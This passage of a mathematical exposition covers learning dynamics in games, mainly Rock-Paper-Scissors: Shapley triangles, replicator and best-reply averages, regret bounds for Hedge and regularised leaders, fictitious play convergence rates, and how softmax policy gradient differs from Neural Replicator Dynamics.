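This lengthening is what spoils the average. On a closed loop, each lap carries the same weight as the others, and the unfinished one counts for less and less. Here the latest stay always takes up 45% of all the time elapsed, because the earlier stays add up to 0.55 + 0.55² + … times its length. At the end of a long stay near scissors, the stay before it (paper) accounts for 25% of the time and the one before that (rock) for 14%. Adding in all earlier laps gives an average of

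(0.16, 0.30, 0.54)

for rock, paper and scissors. The strategy then moves to the rock corner, and the average heads straight towards it, until it reaches (0.54, 0.16, 0.30). After that it turns towards paper and gets to (0.30, 0.54, 0.16). These three points are the corners of a triangle, and the average goes round it once every time T grows about sixfold. It goes on doing so forever, in ever longer laps.

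The best-reply dynamics lead to the same triangle, which consists of the points where V is zero. V still satisfies V̇ = −V along each straight piece of the path, but it now equals −0.15 at the equilibrium, so it rises to zero from inside the triangle and falls to zero from outside. At each corner, two actions tie for best with a payoff of zero. *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Viossat, 2012) gives the corner nearest scissors for a win of ε and a loss of 1 as (ε², ε, 1)/(1 + ε + ε²), which is the first of the three points above when ε = 0.55.

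Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, named such figures after Lloyd Shapley. In 1964, Shapley found a two-player game in which players who always reply optimally to the average of the opponent's past play never reach equilibrium.

The theorem on limit sets alone does not determine where the average goes in this game, because both the equilibrium and the whole triangle satisfy its conditions. Ruling out the equilibrium takes a direct argument like the one about lengthening stays. *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors* (Gaunersdorfer, 1991) makes that argument rigorous for general cyclic paths along the edges. Gaunersdorfer reports that Zeeman seems to have noticed the effect first but did not publish it. She also treats the borderline case in which the path approaches the edge but each stay is longer than the last by only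 a constant amount. The latest stay's share of the total time then shrinks to zero, so the triangle shrinks to a point and the average converges.

Along the triangle, if both players use the average strategy, each could gain between 0.13 and 0.15 per round by switching to a best reply. NashConv adds the two players' gains, so for the average it stays between about 0.27 and 0.29, however long the learner trains.

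Simulations of this game also have a numerical problem. Gaunersdorfer points out that a computer cannot represent arbitrarily small frequencies, so a simulated path eventually sticks at one corner. In the example with a first stay of 10 units, the ninth stay lasts about 1,200, and a probability that shrinks at rate 1 for that long falls far below the smallest positive number in double precision. The simulated average then converges to a single pure action, but only because of rounding.

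Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved that averaged replicator paths agree with best-reply paths in the same way for Shapley's own game and for a three-player version of matching pennies due to Jordan. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) generalises the results of Shapley and Jordan. It uses a graph with one node for each combination of pure actions and an arrow wherever one player gains by switching alone. If a cycle in this graph has no arrows leading out of it, the cycle attracts replicator paths. The paper also gives a polynomial-time test for the stability of other cycles.

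### How far away the average can end

In the 0.55 game the average circles the equilibrium. With a fourth action, the average can instead move away from the equilibrium entirely, as Viossat (2008) showed in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*. Suppose the added action earns −0.10 against rock, paper or scissors and 0 against itself, while the other three each earn −0.05 against it. The mixture of equal thirds earns −0.15 against itself, so a player would do better to switch to the fourth action, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to play it. But a population that starts near the edge of the original triangle, with little of the fourth action, spends nearly all its time near the three corners. There the most common action earns about 0 and the fourth earns −0.10, so the fourth action dies out and its share of the average tends to zero.

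In the smaller game, play that starts near the equilibrium still converges to it. But Viossat's 2012 paper constructs a game with seven actions and a single equilibrium in which, from almost all starting points, the replicator dynamics eliminate every action used at equilibrium.

### Permanence

Zero-sum payoffs can keep the probabilities away from zero, and so can permanence, which means that every interior path eventually enters and stays in one fixed region inside the triangle, away from its edges. The time average then converges to the interior equilibrium, which is unique in a permanent game.

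Hofbauer and Sigmund give a test for permanence that uses only the rest points of the replicator dynamics on the boundary. The game is permanent if some interior mixture p earns more against each of these points than the point earns against itself. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only boundary rest points are the three corners, where everyone ties and earns zero. If a win pays w and a loss costs 1, the uniform mixture earns (w − 1)/3 against each pure action, so the game is permanent whenever w is above 1.

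When there are three actions, permanence adds little because the current strategy converges as well. With four or more, the replicator dynamics can settle into a loop, and chaotic motion has appeared in simulations. If the game is permanent, the time average still converges to the equilibrium. Hofbauer and colleagues conjecture that, apart from exceptional payoffs, a game is permanent exactly when its interior equilibrium attracts every best-reply path.

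### Three players

Most of the argument about softened best replies applies to any number of players. Each player's current strategy is a softened best reply to the average payoffs of that player's actions so far, however the others have played. With two players, these averages equal the payoffs against the opponent's average strategy, but with three they generally differ from the payoffs against the opponents' average strategies.

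In Plank's three-player counterexample of 1997, all of a player's actions earn the same on average over each lap of the closed path, just as in a two-player game. But some actions would earn more than others against the other two players' average strategies. The theorem on limit sets still covers games with more players if payoffs remain linear. Jordan's matching pennies is one such game because each player's payoff depends on only one of the two opponents.

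### People in the laboratory

Unstable cyclic games are hard to tell apart from stable ones by average play alone. In 2012, Hoffman and colleagues ran 30 sessions in which eight people played 100 rounds each, with a loss of 1 and a win of 0.1, 1 or 3. Average play was close to equal thirds in all three games, and slightly further away only when a win was worth 0.1. Equal thirds is both the equilibrium and the centre of the Shapley triangle, so an average near it is only weak evidence of which way people were learning.

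A lopsided game allows a better test if theory gives one definite prediction for the unstable case. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) supplies one for players who reply to a weighted average of past play in which recent rounds count more. Such players do not slow down as their history grows, so they circle the Shapley triangle at a steady speed, and the average of what they play converges. Its limit is close to the mean position over one lap of the best-reply path, which the paper calls the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon". In one of the paper's examples the equilibrium is (0.28, 0.31, 0.41) and the TASP is (0.29, 0.34, 0.37), so an experimenter could easily mistake one for the other.

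Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, designed payoffs to separate the Nash equilibrium from the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP). Relative to a tie, their unstable game has wins of 12, 12 and 6 points and losses of 60, 60 and 30. Their stable game swaps the wins and losses. Both games have the equilibrium (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which pays 48 points. The TASP of the unstable game is about (0.24, 0.31, 0.45) and pays 51.1. A third game mirrors the unstable one, so the cycle should run the other way and the TASP should favour rock instead of paper.

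The experiment had 11 sessions of eight students, each with 25 periods of three minutes. Every student played against the average strategy of the group and saw a triangle on the screen, coloured by how much each mixed strategy would currently earn. In some periods students could change their strategy at any moment, either instantly or by a gradual slide that took ten seconds from corner to corner. In others they chose once every nine seconds.

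| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium, all games** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| **TASP, unstable game** | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 51.1 |
| **Unstable game, instant changes** | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.8 |
| **Unstable game, slow changes** | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.1 |
| **TASP, mirrored game** | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 51.1 |
| **Mirrored game, slow changes** | 0.303 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 48.8 |
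| **Stable game, slow changes** | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 48.0 |
| **Stable game, nine-second rounds, pure actions** | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.433 | 47.6 |

When strategies could change only slowly, the group's strategy circled the equilibrium about ten times per period in the unstable games, in opposite directions in the two mirrored versions, as predicted. In all five conditions with unstable payoffs, average play deviated from the equilibrium toward the TASP, and students earned more than the equilibrium payoff. Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium in all five conditions and the TASP in two.

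The mirrored game is the best evidence for the TASP, because the equilibrium doesn't explain why rock and paper swap places. But in nine-second rounds, students tilted towards paper just as strongly in the stable game, which has no Shapley triangle, as in the unstable game (last row of the table). Some of the tilt must therefore come from something other than cycling around a triangle.

Play did not fully follow the simple dynamics in either kind of game. In the stable game the cycles should have died out, but in the later periods the group still strayed about 0.1 from equilibrium. In the unstable games the cycles were wider but stayed well inside the Shapley triangle, whereas the replicator dynamics would have carried play out to the edge of the simplex. Cason and colleagues think that people reply imprecisely to the current state. If so, their students were playing a softened best reply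 whose softening stays fixed instead of fading like 1/T, and the theory then predicts smaller cycles in the unstable games.

### Harmonic games

To find a larger class of games in which the replicator dynamics keep returning close to where they started, one can ask what zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium have in common. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024), by Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, studies harmonic games. A game is harmonic if, at every combination of pure actions, the gains from each player switching alone to each of their other actions add up to zero, with losses counted as negative. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, when rock meets scissors, the winner would lose 2 by switching to paper and 1 by switching to scissors, while the loser would gain 1 with rock and 2 with paper, so the sum is zero.

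Because expected payoffs are weighted averages over such combinations, the gains also add up to zero when players mix. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each action's probability grows at a rate equal to the gain from switching to that action. The sum of the logarithms of all players' probabilities is therefore constant, however many players there are, and no probability can drift to zero. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski used conservation of volume to prove that replicator learners in every harmonic game return arbitrarily close to almost any starting point infinitely often. Zero-sum games need an extra condition for this recurrence. Boone and Piliouras (2019) proved in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that one-population play in a symmetric zero-sum game is recurrent if and only if the game has an interior equilibrium, which harmonic games always have.

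The biased game with ν = 3 does not satisfy the definition as stated. When both players play rock, each would gain 1 by switching to paper and lose 3 by switching to scissors, so the total for both is −4. Weighting each gain by the equilibrium probability of its action makes each player's total 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0. The same weighting works in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, and it turns the sum of logarithms back into K.

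Two-player harmonic games are rescaled zero-sum games. Apart from payoffs that a player's own choice cannot affect, one player's payoffs are the other's multiplied by a negative constant that depends on how many actions each has. The time averages therefore converge for the same reason as in zero-sum games. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjecture that rescaled zero-sum games are the only two-player games in which two separate replicator learners have a stable and isolated interior equilibrium.

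The class is much wider with three or more players. In those games, however, recurrence does not guarantee that the average strategies form an equilibrium, as Plank's example shows.

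## Low regret: other learning rules whose averages converge

The averaging proof for the replicator dynamics requires every action's probability to stay above a fixed positive number, which fails in zero-sum games when a learner updates in discrete steps. Another argument requires only that neither player would have done much better by playing one action throughout. It works in both discrete and continuous time and covers several other learning rules.

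### Regret

A learner's regret is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus what the learner earned. Suppose that in ten rounds of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors the opponent plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. Always playing paper would have earned 5 − 2 = 3, always playing rock −1 and always playing scissors −2. A learner who earned 1 has a regret of 2, or 0.2 per round. When players mix, expected payoffs take the place of actual ones. If Player 1 plays x_t in round t and Player 2 plays y_t, Player 1's regret after T rounds is

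maxₐ Σ_t (Ay_t)ₐ − Σ_t x_t·Ay_t.

A no-regret rule guarantees that a player's regret per round goes to zero or below, whatever the opponent does. Researchers have known since Hannan's work in the 1950s that such rules exist (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012, *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*).

The replicator dynamics has low regret. Under it, ln xₐ grows at a rate equal to action a's payoff minus the average payoff, which is also the rate at which the learner's regret for not always playing a builds up. After time T this regret is therefore ln(xₐ(T)/xₐ(0)), which is at most ln n if the learner starts with equal probability on all n actions, however long the game lasts. Hofbauer and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about the opponent or the game.

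### From low regret to equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most ε, then the two time-averaged strategies have a NashConv of at most 2ε. To prove it, let v̄ be the average payoff per round that Player 1 actually earned. Payoffs are linear, so Player 1's average regret is

maxₐ (Aȳ)ₐ − v̄,

where ȳ is the average of Player 2's strategies. Player 2 lost v̄ per round and could have held the loss to the smallest entry of x̄ᵀA, so Player 2's average regret is

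v̄ − min_b (x̄ᵀA)_b.

Adding the two average regrets cancels v̄ and leaves the most Player 1 can earn against ȳ minus the least Player 2 can concede against x̄. This difference is exactly the NashConv of (x̄, ȳ), so the bound of 2ε follows.

The theorem applies only to average strategies. Two players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors, both playing the same move each round, have zero regret after each full cycle, although their current strategies are never close to equilibrium.

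The cancellation of v̄ also requires a zero-sum game. In the cyclic game with a win of 0.55 and a loss of 1, replicator learners have a regret of at most ln 3, although their average strategy keeps circling the Shapley triangle. They mostly tie, so they earn about 0, and no fixed action would have earned more. Two players who drew their actions independently from the average strategy would tie less often and lose on average. The learners' low regret depends on their playing the same action at the same time, which can't be seen from the averages. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in some games that are not zero-sum, joint play can have no regret while using only actions that are always worse than some other action.

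### Hedge

Hedge multiplies each probability by an exponential of the action's latest payoff and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If uₐ(t) is the payoff of action a in round t and η is the step size, then

xₐ(t+1) = xₐ(t)·exp(η uₐ(t)) / Z_t,  where Z_t = Σ_b x_b(t)·exp(η u_b(t)).

Suppose a player in self-play at ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors starts from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with η = 0.5. Rock earns 0, paper 0.4 and scissors −0.4, so the multipliers are 1, 1.221 and 0.819. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.6, 0.244 and 0.164, which sum to Z = 1.008. Dividing by Z gives the next strategy, (0.595, 0.242, 0.162).

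The regret bound comes from following one action over all T rounds. From a uniform start, action a ends with probability (1/n)·exp(η Σ_t uₐ(t)), divided by the product of all the Z_t. This cannot exceed 1, so

η Σ_t uₐ(t) ≤ ln n + Σ_t ln Z_t.

If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives ln Z_t ≤ η x_t·u(t) + η²/2. Substituting this and dividing by η gives

regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2.

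The first term bounds the regret from moving slowly away from the uniform start, and the second bounds the regret from overshooting. The two are equal at η = √(2 ln n/T), where total regret is at most √(2T ln n). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the step is 0.015 and the regret is at most 148, or 0.015 per round. If both players use Hedge, the NashConv of their averages is at most 0.03. Reducing this bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. In the biased game with ν = 3, where payoffs range from −3 to 3, the bound is three times as large. A learner who does not know T in advance can restart with a smaller step each time the number of rounds doubles.

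If η stays constant, the second term does not shrink, so the bound on average regret tends to η/2. This guarantees only that the NashConv of the averages eventually comes within η of zero.

### Following a regularised leader

Hedge belongs to a family called follow-the-regularised-leader. Let Sₐ be the total payoff that action a would have earned so far. The simplest idea is to play the leader, the action with the highest total. A regularised version plays the strategy x that maximises

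S·x − h(x)/η,

where the regulariser h is a strictly convex function that penalises putting too much probability on one action. With h = Σ xₐ log xₐ, the negative of the entropy, the solution is the softmax of ηS. That gives Hedge in discrete time and the replicator dynamics in continuous time.

If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the solution is the point of the triangle nearest to ηS. For ηS = (0.5, 0.1, −0.3), that point is (0.7, 0.3, 0), whereas the softmax gives (0.47, 0.32, 0.21). The squared penalty can therefore give an action zero probability, which the entropy penalty never does.

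*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, in continuous time with η = 1, every rule in the family has regret of at most the largest value of h minus its smallest. This difference is ln n for the entropy, which matches the replicator's bound, and (1 − 1/n)/2 for the squared penalty, or one third with three actions. Both players' average regret therefore shrinks like 1/T, and so does the NashConv of their averages.

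The current strategies also behave like the replicator's. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found a constant of motion for the whole family in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. With the entropy, this constant reduces to −K. It keeps the differences between the scores bounded, and the motion of those differences preserves volume, so almost every path is recurrent. The same holds if the two players use different regularisers, or if many players on a network play zero-sum games with their neighbours. When no interior equilibrium exists, play approaches the smallest set of actions that contains every equilibrium and keeps moving among them. It can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, and it is pure.

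### Gradient ascent on the probabilities

Against an opponent who plays y, the expected payoff x·Ay changes with xₐ at the rate (Ay)ₐ. Gradient ascent on the probabilities therefore adds η times each action's payoff to its probability. The result usually leaves the triangle, so the learner projects it back to the nearest valid strategy. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) showed that in games with two actions per player and infinitely small steps, either the strategies converge to an equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. Zinkevich (2003) proved that if the steps shrink suitably, the rule has regret of order √T with any number of actions and against any opponent.

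With a fixed step, the proof follows the distance to one pure action, written eₐ. Projection never moves a point further from a valid strategy, so

|x(t+1) − eₐ|² ≤ |x(t) − eₐ|² − 2η u(t)·(eₐ − x(t)) + η²|u(t)|².

The middle term contains u(t)·(eₐ − x(t)), which is what action a would have gained over the learner in round t. The squared distance starts at 1 − 1/n if the learner begins at the uniform strategy, and it cannot fall below zero, so summing over rounds bounds the total gain. With payoffs between −1 and 1, |u|² is at most n, and the best fixed step size gives a regret of at most √((n − 1)T). This bound is 1.41√T for three actions, close to Hedge's bound of 1.48√T, but for 100 actions it is 9.9√T, compared with 3.0√T for Hedge.

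Researchers use the name "gradient ascent" for two slightly different rules. One projects from the current strategy, as above. The other keeps the running totals S and projects ηS at each step, which makes it the follow-the-regularised-leader rule with the squared penalty. The two rules agree as long as every probability stays positive. Once a probability reaches zero, only the second rule keeps a record of how badly that action is doing.

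### The payoff-rate test

In each of these rules, a quantity for each action changes at a rate equal to that action's payoff, plus or minus a term shared by all actions, such as the average payoff. The quantity is log xₐ for the replicator, xₐ for gradient ascent away from the edges of the simplex, and the score Sₐ for every follow-the-regularised-leader rule. The shared term cancels when two actions are compared.

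This gives a test for any learning rule. It passes if the strategy depends on numbers fₐ, one for each action, such that

dfₐ/dt = (payoff of action a now) + (an amount common to all actions).

Integrating as in the averaging proof and subtracting one action from another gives

[fₐ(T) − f_b(T)] − [fₐ(0) − f_b(0)] = T·[(Aȳ)ₐ − (Aȳ)_b].

If the differences between the numbers grow more slowly than T, the payoffs of all actions against the opponent's average strategy become equal as T grows. Over one lap of a closed loop they are exactly equal, as with the replicator. For gradient ascent, the coordinates are probabilities, so the left side is at most 2, and any two payoffs against the average differ by at most 2/T while the path stays inside the triangle.

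A rule's plain time average can miss the equilibrium if the rule multiplies payoffs by a factor that depends on the current strategy. The payoffs that balance over a cycle are then the ones weighted by this multiplier. A payoff that arrives when the multiplier is 0.6 moves the learner three times as far as the same payoff when the multiplier is 0.2. The average in the zero-sum game with periodically rescaled payoffs missed the equilibrium for a similar reason, since the rescaling gave some parts of the cycle more weight. Softmax policy gradient has such a multiplier because it multiplies each action's payoff advantage by the action's own probability.

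### What finite steps change

In continuous time, the scores in follow-the-regularised-leader move along a level curve of a convex function, often called the energy. A finite step follows the tangent to that curve, so it lands on the curve or outside it, and the energy never falls. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) shows this for self-play in symmetric zero-sum games.

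In self-play, Hedge lowers K = Σ pₐ log xₐ by exactly ln Z_t at each step. Since the average payoff is zero and the exponential function is convex, ln Z_t is positive unless all the actions the learner uses earn the same. In the worked step, Z was 1.008, so K fell by 0.008 and the product x₁x₂x₃ fell from 0.0240 to 0.0234. The replicator would have kept this product constant.

Close to the centre of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, a Hedge step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²/3), so play drifts outward for any step size η > 0. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 109 steps and the distance doubles about every 416 steps, or just under four laps. With η = 0.01, doubling takes about 41,600 steps.

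Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, Hedge moves away from such equilibria and towards the boundary, even if the players use different step sizes or steps that shrink over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, reached the same conclusion for any constant step, so Hedge with a constant step lacks the replicator's recurrence. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play with a fixed step concentrates near pure strategies when players draw an action each round instead of using expected payoffs.

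This drift is consistent with the guarantee for the average. The regret proof used only the fact that no probability exceeds 1, which remains true as the outward spiral pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. With a constant step, the guarantee gives only an upper bound of order η on the lasting error, so the actual error may be smaller.

### Fictitious play

Removing the regulariser, which amounts to taking an infinite step, makes the learner follow the leader. When both players do this, the result is fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to solve games. In every round, each player plays a pure best reply to the average of the opponent's past actions. In continuous time, fictitious play follows the best-reply dynamics, but more slowly. In *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021) distinguish fictitious play, which replies to the average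 strategy, from regularised learners, which reply to the average payoffs. The distinction matters when payoffs are not linear.

Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give a game in which two players earn 0 unless they choose the same action. Matching on one action pays the first player 1 and the second √2, and matching on the other reverses these payoffs. If they start on different actions, both always switch at the same moment, so they never match and earn 0 forever. Each could have averaged at least 0.58 per round with a fixed action.

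In zero-sum games, the averages of fictitious play converge, as Robinson proved in 1951. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works out the sequence for ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors when ties go to rock first, then paper, then scissors. Both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times and so on. After 900 rounds, they have each played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. Rock and scissors would each have earned 20 points against that record, so the NashConv of the averages is 2 × 20/900, or about 0.044.

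The leading total stays constant while a player repeats the leading action, because an action earns 0 against itself. The total can rise only when the players switch. The first m runs take m² rounds, so the number of switches and the leading total both grow like √T. Dividing by T gives a NashConv of about 4/(3√T).

In 1959 Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at the rate 1/√T in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof guarantees only a rate of T^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of actions available to the two players. For a three-by-three game, this is T^(−1/4).

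Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted the version of the conjecture that allows arbitrary tie-breaking at each step. In their game, one player wins a point whenever both choose the same action out of n, and a suitable sequence of tie-breaks slows convergence to T^(−1/n). They build the sequence by induction. For three actions, the winning player repeats one action while the other player brings all three totals level. The players then copy a slow two-action run on the other two actions until the counts are level again, and each such cycle widens the gap. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono later proved that a fixed order of preference among tied actions restores the 1/√T rate in the same game.

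Wang disproved the weaker form with an example that has no ties after the first round. The game has ten actions per player, nine of them in three linked copies of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Play stays in one copy for about T^(2/3) rounds and then moves to the next. The links between the copies cancel earlier progress, so each stay begins almost like a new game and adds about T^(1/3) to the leading total. There are about T^(1/3) stays, so the total grows like T^(2/3) and the NashConv of the averages falls only like T^(−1/3).

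Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to every rate T^(−1/k) with k at least 2. Their construction uses games with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player, and they verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. If all the constants were 1, reaching a NashConv of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds for k = 2, 10⁸ rounds for k = 4 with 20 actions, and 10¹⁶ rounds for k = 8 with 76 actions. So no single power of T bounds the error in all zero-sum games. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that Karlin's conjecture remains open for games with random payoffs.

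Convergence here means that NashConv goes to zero. If a game has many equilibria, the average can keep moving among them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which the average under fictitious play never converges to a single point, however ties are broken. In a game with one equilibrium, such as biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, the average must approach that equilibrium.

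### Constant steps that still work

The pattern of ever longer runs also appears in gradient ascent with a constant step. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies the version that keeps running totals, in zero-sum games with two actions per player and a unique interior equilibrium. One example is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. From any start except the equilibrium, the strategies spiral outwards, and after finitely many steps, in every round at least one player plays a pure action. Each rotation increases the energy by roughly a constant and takes a number of rounds proportional to the energy. After k rotations, about k² rounds have passed, so regret grows like √T, as in the Rock-Paper-Scissors run above. The averages therefore converge to the exact equilibrium for any fixed step. The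 best previously known bound on regret for fixed steps grew in proportion to T, which does not guarantee convergence to the exact equilibrium.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues extended the result to weighted Rock-Paper-Scissors with any number of actions. The actions form a circle, and each beats one neighbour and loses to the other by amounts that can differ from pair to pair. The biased game is the three-action case with weights ν, 1 and 1. They assume that both players start from the same strategy and use the same rule. Under fictitious play, regret is then at most of order √T however ties are broken, so Karlin's conjecture holds for all these games. In the unweighted game, one tie-breaking rule keeps regret bounded.

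For gradient ascent, they proved the same √T bound when the constant step is large enough, from every start except those at which two actions earn exactly the same. In the biased game with ν = 3, any step above 2 is large enough if the learner starts from equal thirds. The opening payoffs are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so with a step of 2.5 the scaled totals after one round are 1.67, 0 and −1.67, and the nearest valid strategy is pure rock. The learner then cycles through the corners much as fictitious play does, with at most a few mixed rounds between corners.

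This result goes against the usual advice to use small steps. In simulations by Lazarsfeld and colleagues, large constant steps produced less regret than steps tuned to the length of the run. The proof works because a large step takes the learner straight to a corner, where the energy stops growing between switches. For smaller constant steps, they proved that play still ends up on the edge of the triangle once the energy is high enough. They left open whether the √T bound holds for these steps and whether Hedge with a constant step does better than its general guarantee. Hedge never reaches a corner exactly, so its energy grows a little in every step.

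Giving extra weight to the latest payoffs can lower the regret of fictitious play further. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), this version has bounded regret in zero-sum games with two actions per player, and experiments suggest the same for larger games.

### Which averages converge

The table covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium is interior. Making the current strategy converge in these games requires a different update.

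| Rule | Time average | Current strategy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replicator dynamics** | Converges, with NashConv at most 2(ln n)/T | Keeps returning near its start | Continuous time; bound for a uniform start |
| **Other regularised leaders** | Converges at rate 1/T | Keeps returning near its start | Continuous time |
| **Hedge, step of order 1/√T** | NashConv of order √(ln n/T) | Moves away from equilibrium | Step chosen for the length of the run |
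| **Hedge, constant step η** | NashConv guaranteed only to within η | Drifts to the boundary | Payoffs between −1 and 1 |
| **Projected gradient ascent, step of order 1/√T** | NashConv of order √(n/T) | Moves away from equilibrium | Step chosen for the length of the run |
| **Projected gradient ascent, constant step** | Converges at rate 1/√T | Ends up on the boundary | Running totals; two actions per player, or weighted Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal starts and a large step |
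| **Fictitious play** | Converges, but in some games slower than any given power of T | Jumps between pure actions | Rate 1/√T in weighted Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal starts |

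## Softmax policy gradient: what the extra probability factor does

Hedge and fictitious play keep a running total for every action. That works in a small game, but not in poker or a video game, where a learner meets more situations than it could ever list. Policy gradient methods do without the list. They adjust the parameters of a function, usually a neural network, in the direction that raises expected payoff fastest. The network outputs one unrestricted number for each action, the logit θₐ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

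xₐ = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b).

In a game as small as Rock-Paper-Scissors, the logits can be the parameters, which makes the softmax policy gradient rule easy to compare with the replicator dynamics.

### The gradient through the softmax

Raising one logit raises the probability of its own action and lowers all the others in proportion to their size:

∂xₐ/∂θₐ = xₐ(1 − xₐ),  ∂x_b/∂θₐ = −xₐx_b for b ≠ a.

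Let uₐ be the payoff of action a against the opponent's current strategy, which the learner treats as fixed. The expected payoff is ū = Σ x_b u_b, and its derivative is

∂ū/∂θₐ = xₐuₐ − xₐ Σ_b x_b u_b = xₐ(uₐ − ū).

The difference uₐ − ū is the action's advantage. Gradient ascent therefore moves each logit at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The replicator dynamics move it by the advantage alone:

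policy gradient: θ̇ₐ = xₐ(uₐ − ū)

replicator: θ̇ₐ = uₐ − ū

The extra factor belongs in the gradient because a small rise in the logit of an action with probability 0.01 barely changes the strategy, and so barely changes the expected payoff. The same factor appears when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it played. An action with probability 0.01 is played about once in a hundred rounds, so its own payoff rarely affects its logit.

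To get the motion of the probabilities, differentiate the softmax over time, which gives ẋₐ = xₐ(θ̇ₐ − Σ x_bθ̇_b). The advantages, weighted by the probabilities, sum to zero, so for the replicator the last term vanishes. For policy gradient it stays:

policy gradient: ẋₐ = xₐ[xₐ(uₐ − ū) − Σ_b x_b²(u_b − ū)]

replicator: ẋₐ = xₐ(uₐ − ū)

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that policy gradient changes a logit by exactly the amount the replicator would change the probability. This explains the difference in speed, because adding 0.01 to a probability of 0.01 doubles it, while adding 0.01 to the action's logit raises the probability by about 1%.

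Suppose the best action earns 1, the only other action earns 0, and the learner plays the best action with probability 0.01, so its advantage is 0.99. Its probability grows at a rate of 0.0099 under the replicator and 0.0002 under policy gradient, about fifty times slower. The gap narrows as the action becomes more common, but the learner spends most of the time while the action is still rare. The table gives the time each rule takes to raise the best action's probability to one half.

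| Starting probability of the best action | Replicator | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| **0.01** | 4.6 | 54 |
| **0.001** | 6.9 | 506 |

As an action's probability x shrinks, the time needed to recover the action grows like log(1/x) under replicator dynamics and like 1/(2x) under softmax policy gradient. A learner that has nearly given up an action can therefore still recover it quickly with replicator dynamics but not with policy gradient.

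### NeuRD

Hennes and colleagues removed the factor while keeping the neural network. Their rule, Neural Replicator Dynamics or NeuRD, starts from the replicator's equation for the logits. One step of size η gives each logit a target, its present value plus η times the advantage. The network then takes a gradient step that reduces the squared distance between its logits and these targets. If w stands for the network's parameters, the two updates are

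policy gradient: w ← w + η Σₐ (uₐ − ū)·∇xₐ

NeuRD: w ← w + η Σₐ (uₐ − ū)·∇θₐ

NeuRD differs from policy gradient only by differentiating the logit instead of the probability. This changes one line of code and adds no computation.

When the game has a single state and the logits are the parameters, ∇θₐ is nonzero only for action a's own logit, so each NeuRD step adds η(uₐ − ū) to that logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the ū terms drop out. After many rounds, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of η times its total past payoff. This is the Hedge algorithm, so NeuRD has the same regret guarantee, and its average play converges in zero-sum games.

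The extra probability factor matters even far from the corners. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with η = 0.5, one Hedge step goes from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.595, 0.242, 0.162). One policy gradient step from the same point goes only to (0.600, 0.208, 0.192), because it also multiplies paper's payoff of 0.4 and scissors' payoff of −0.4 by their probability, 0.2, before adding them to the logits.

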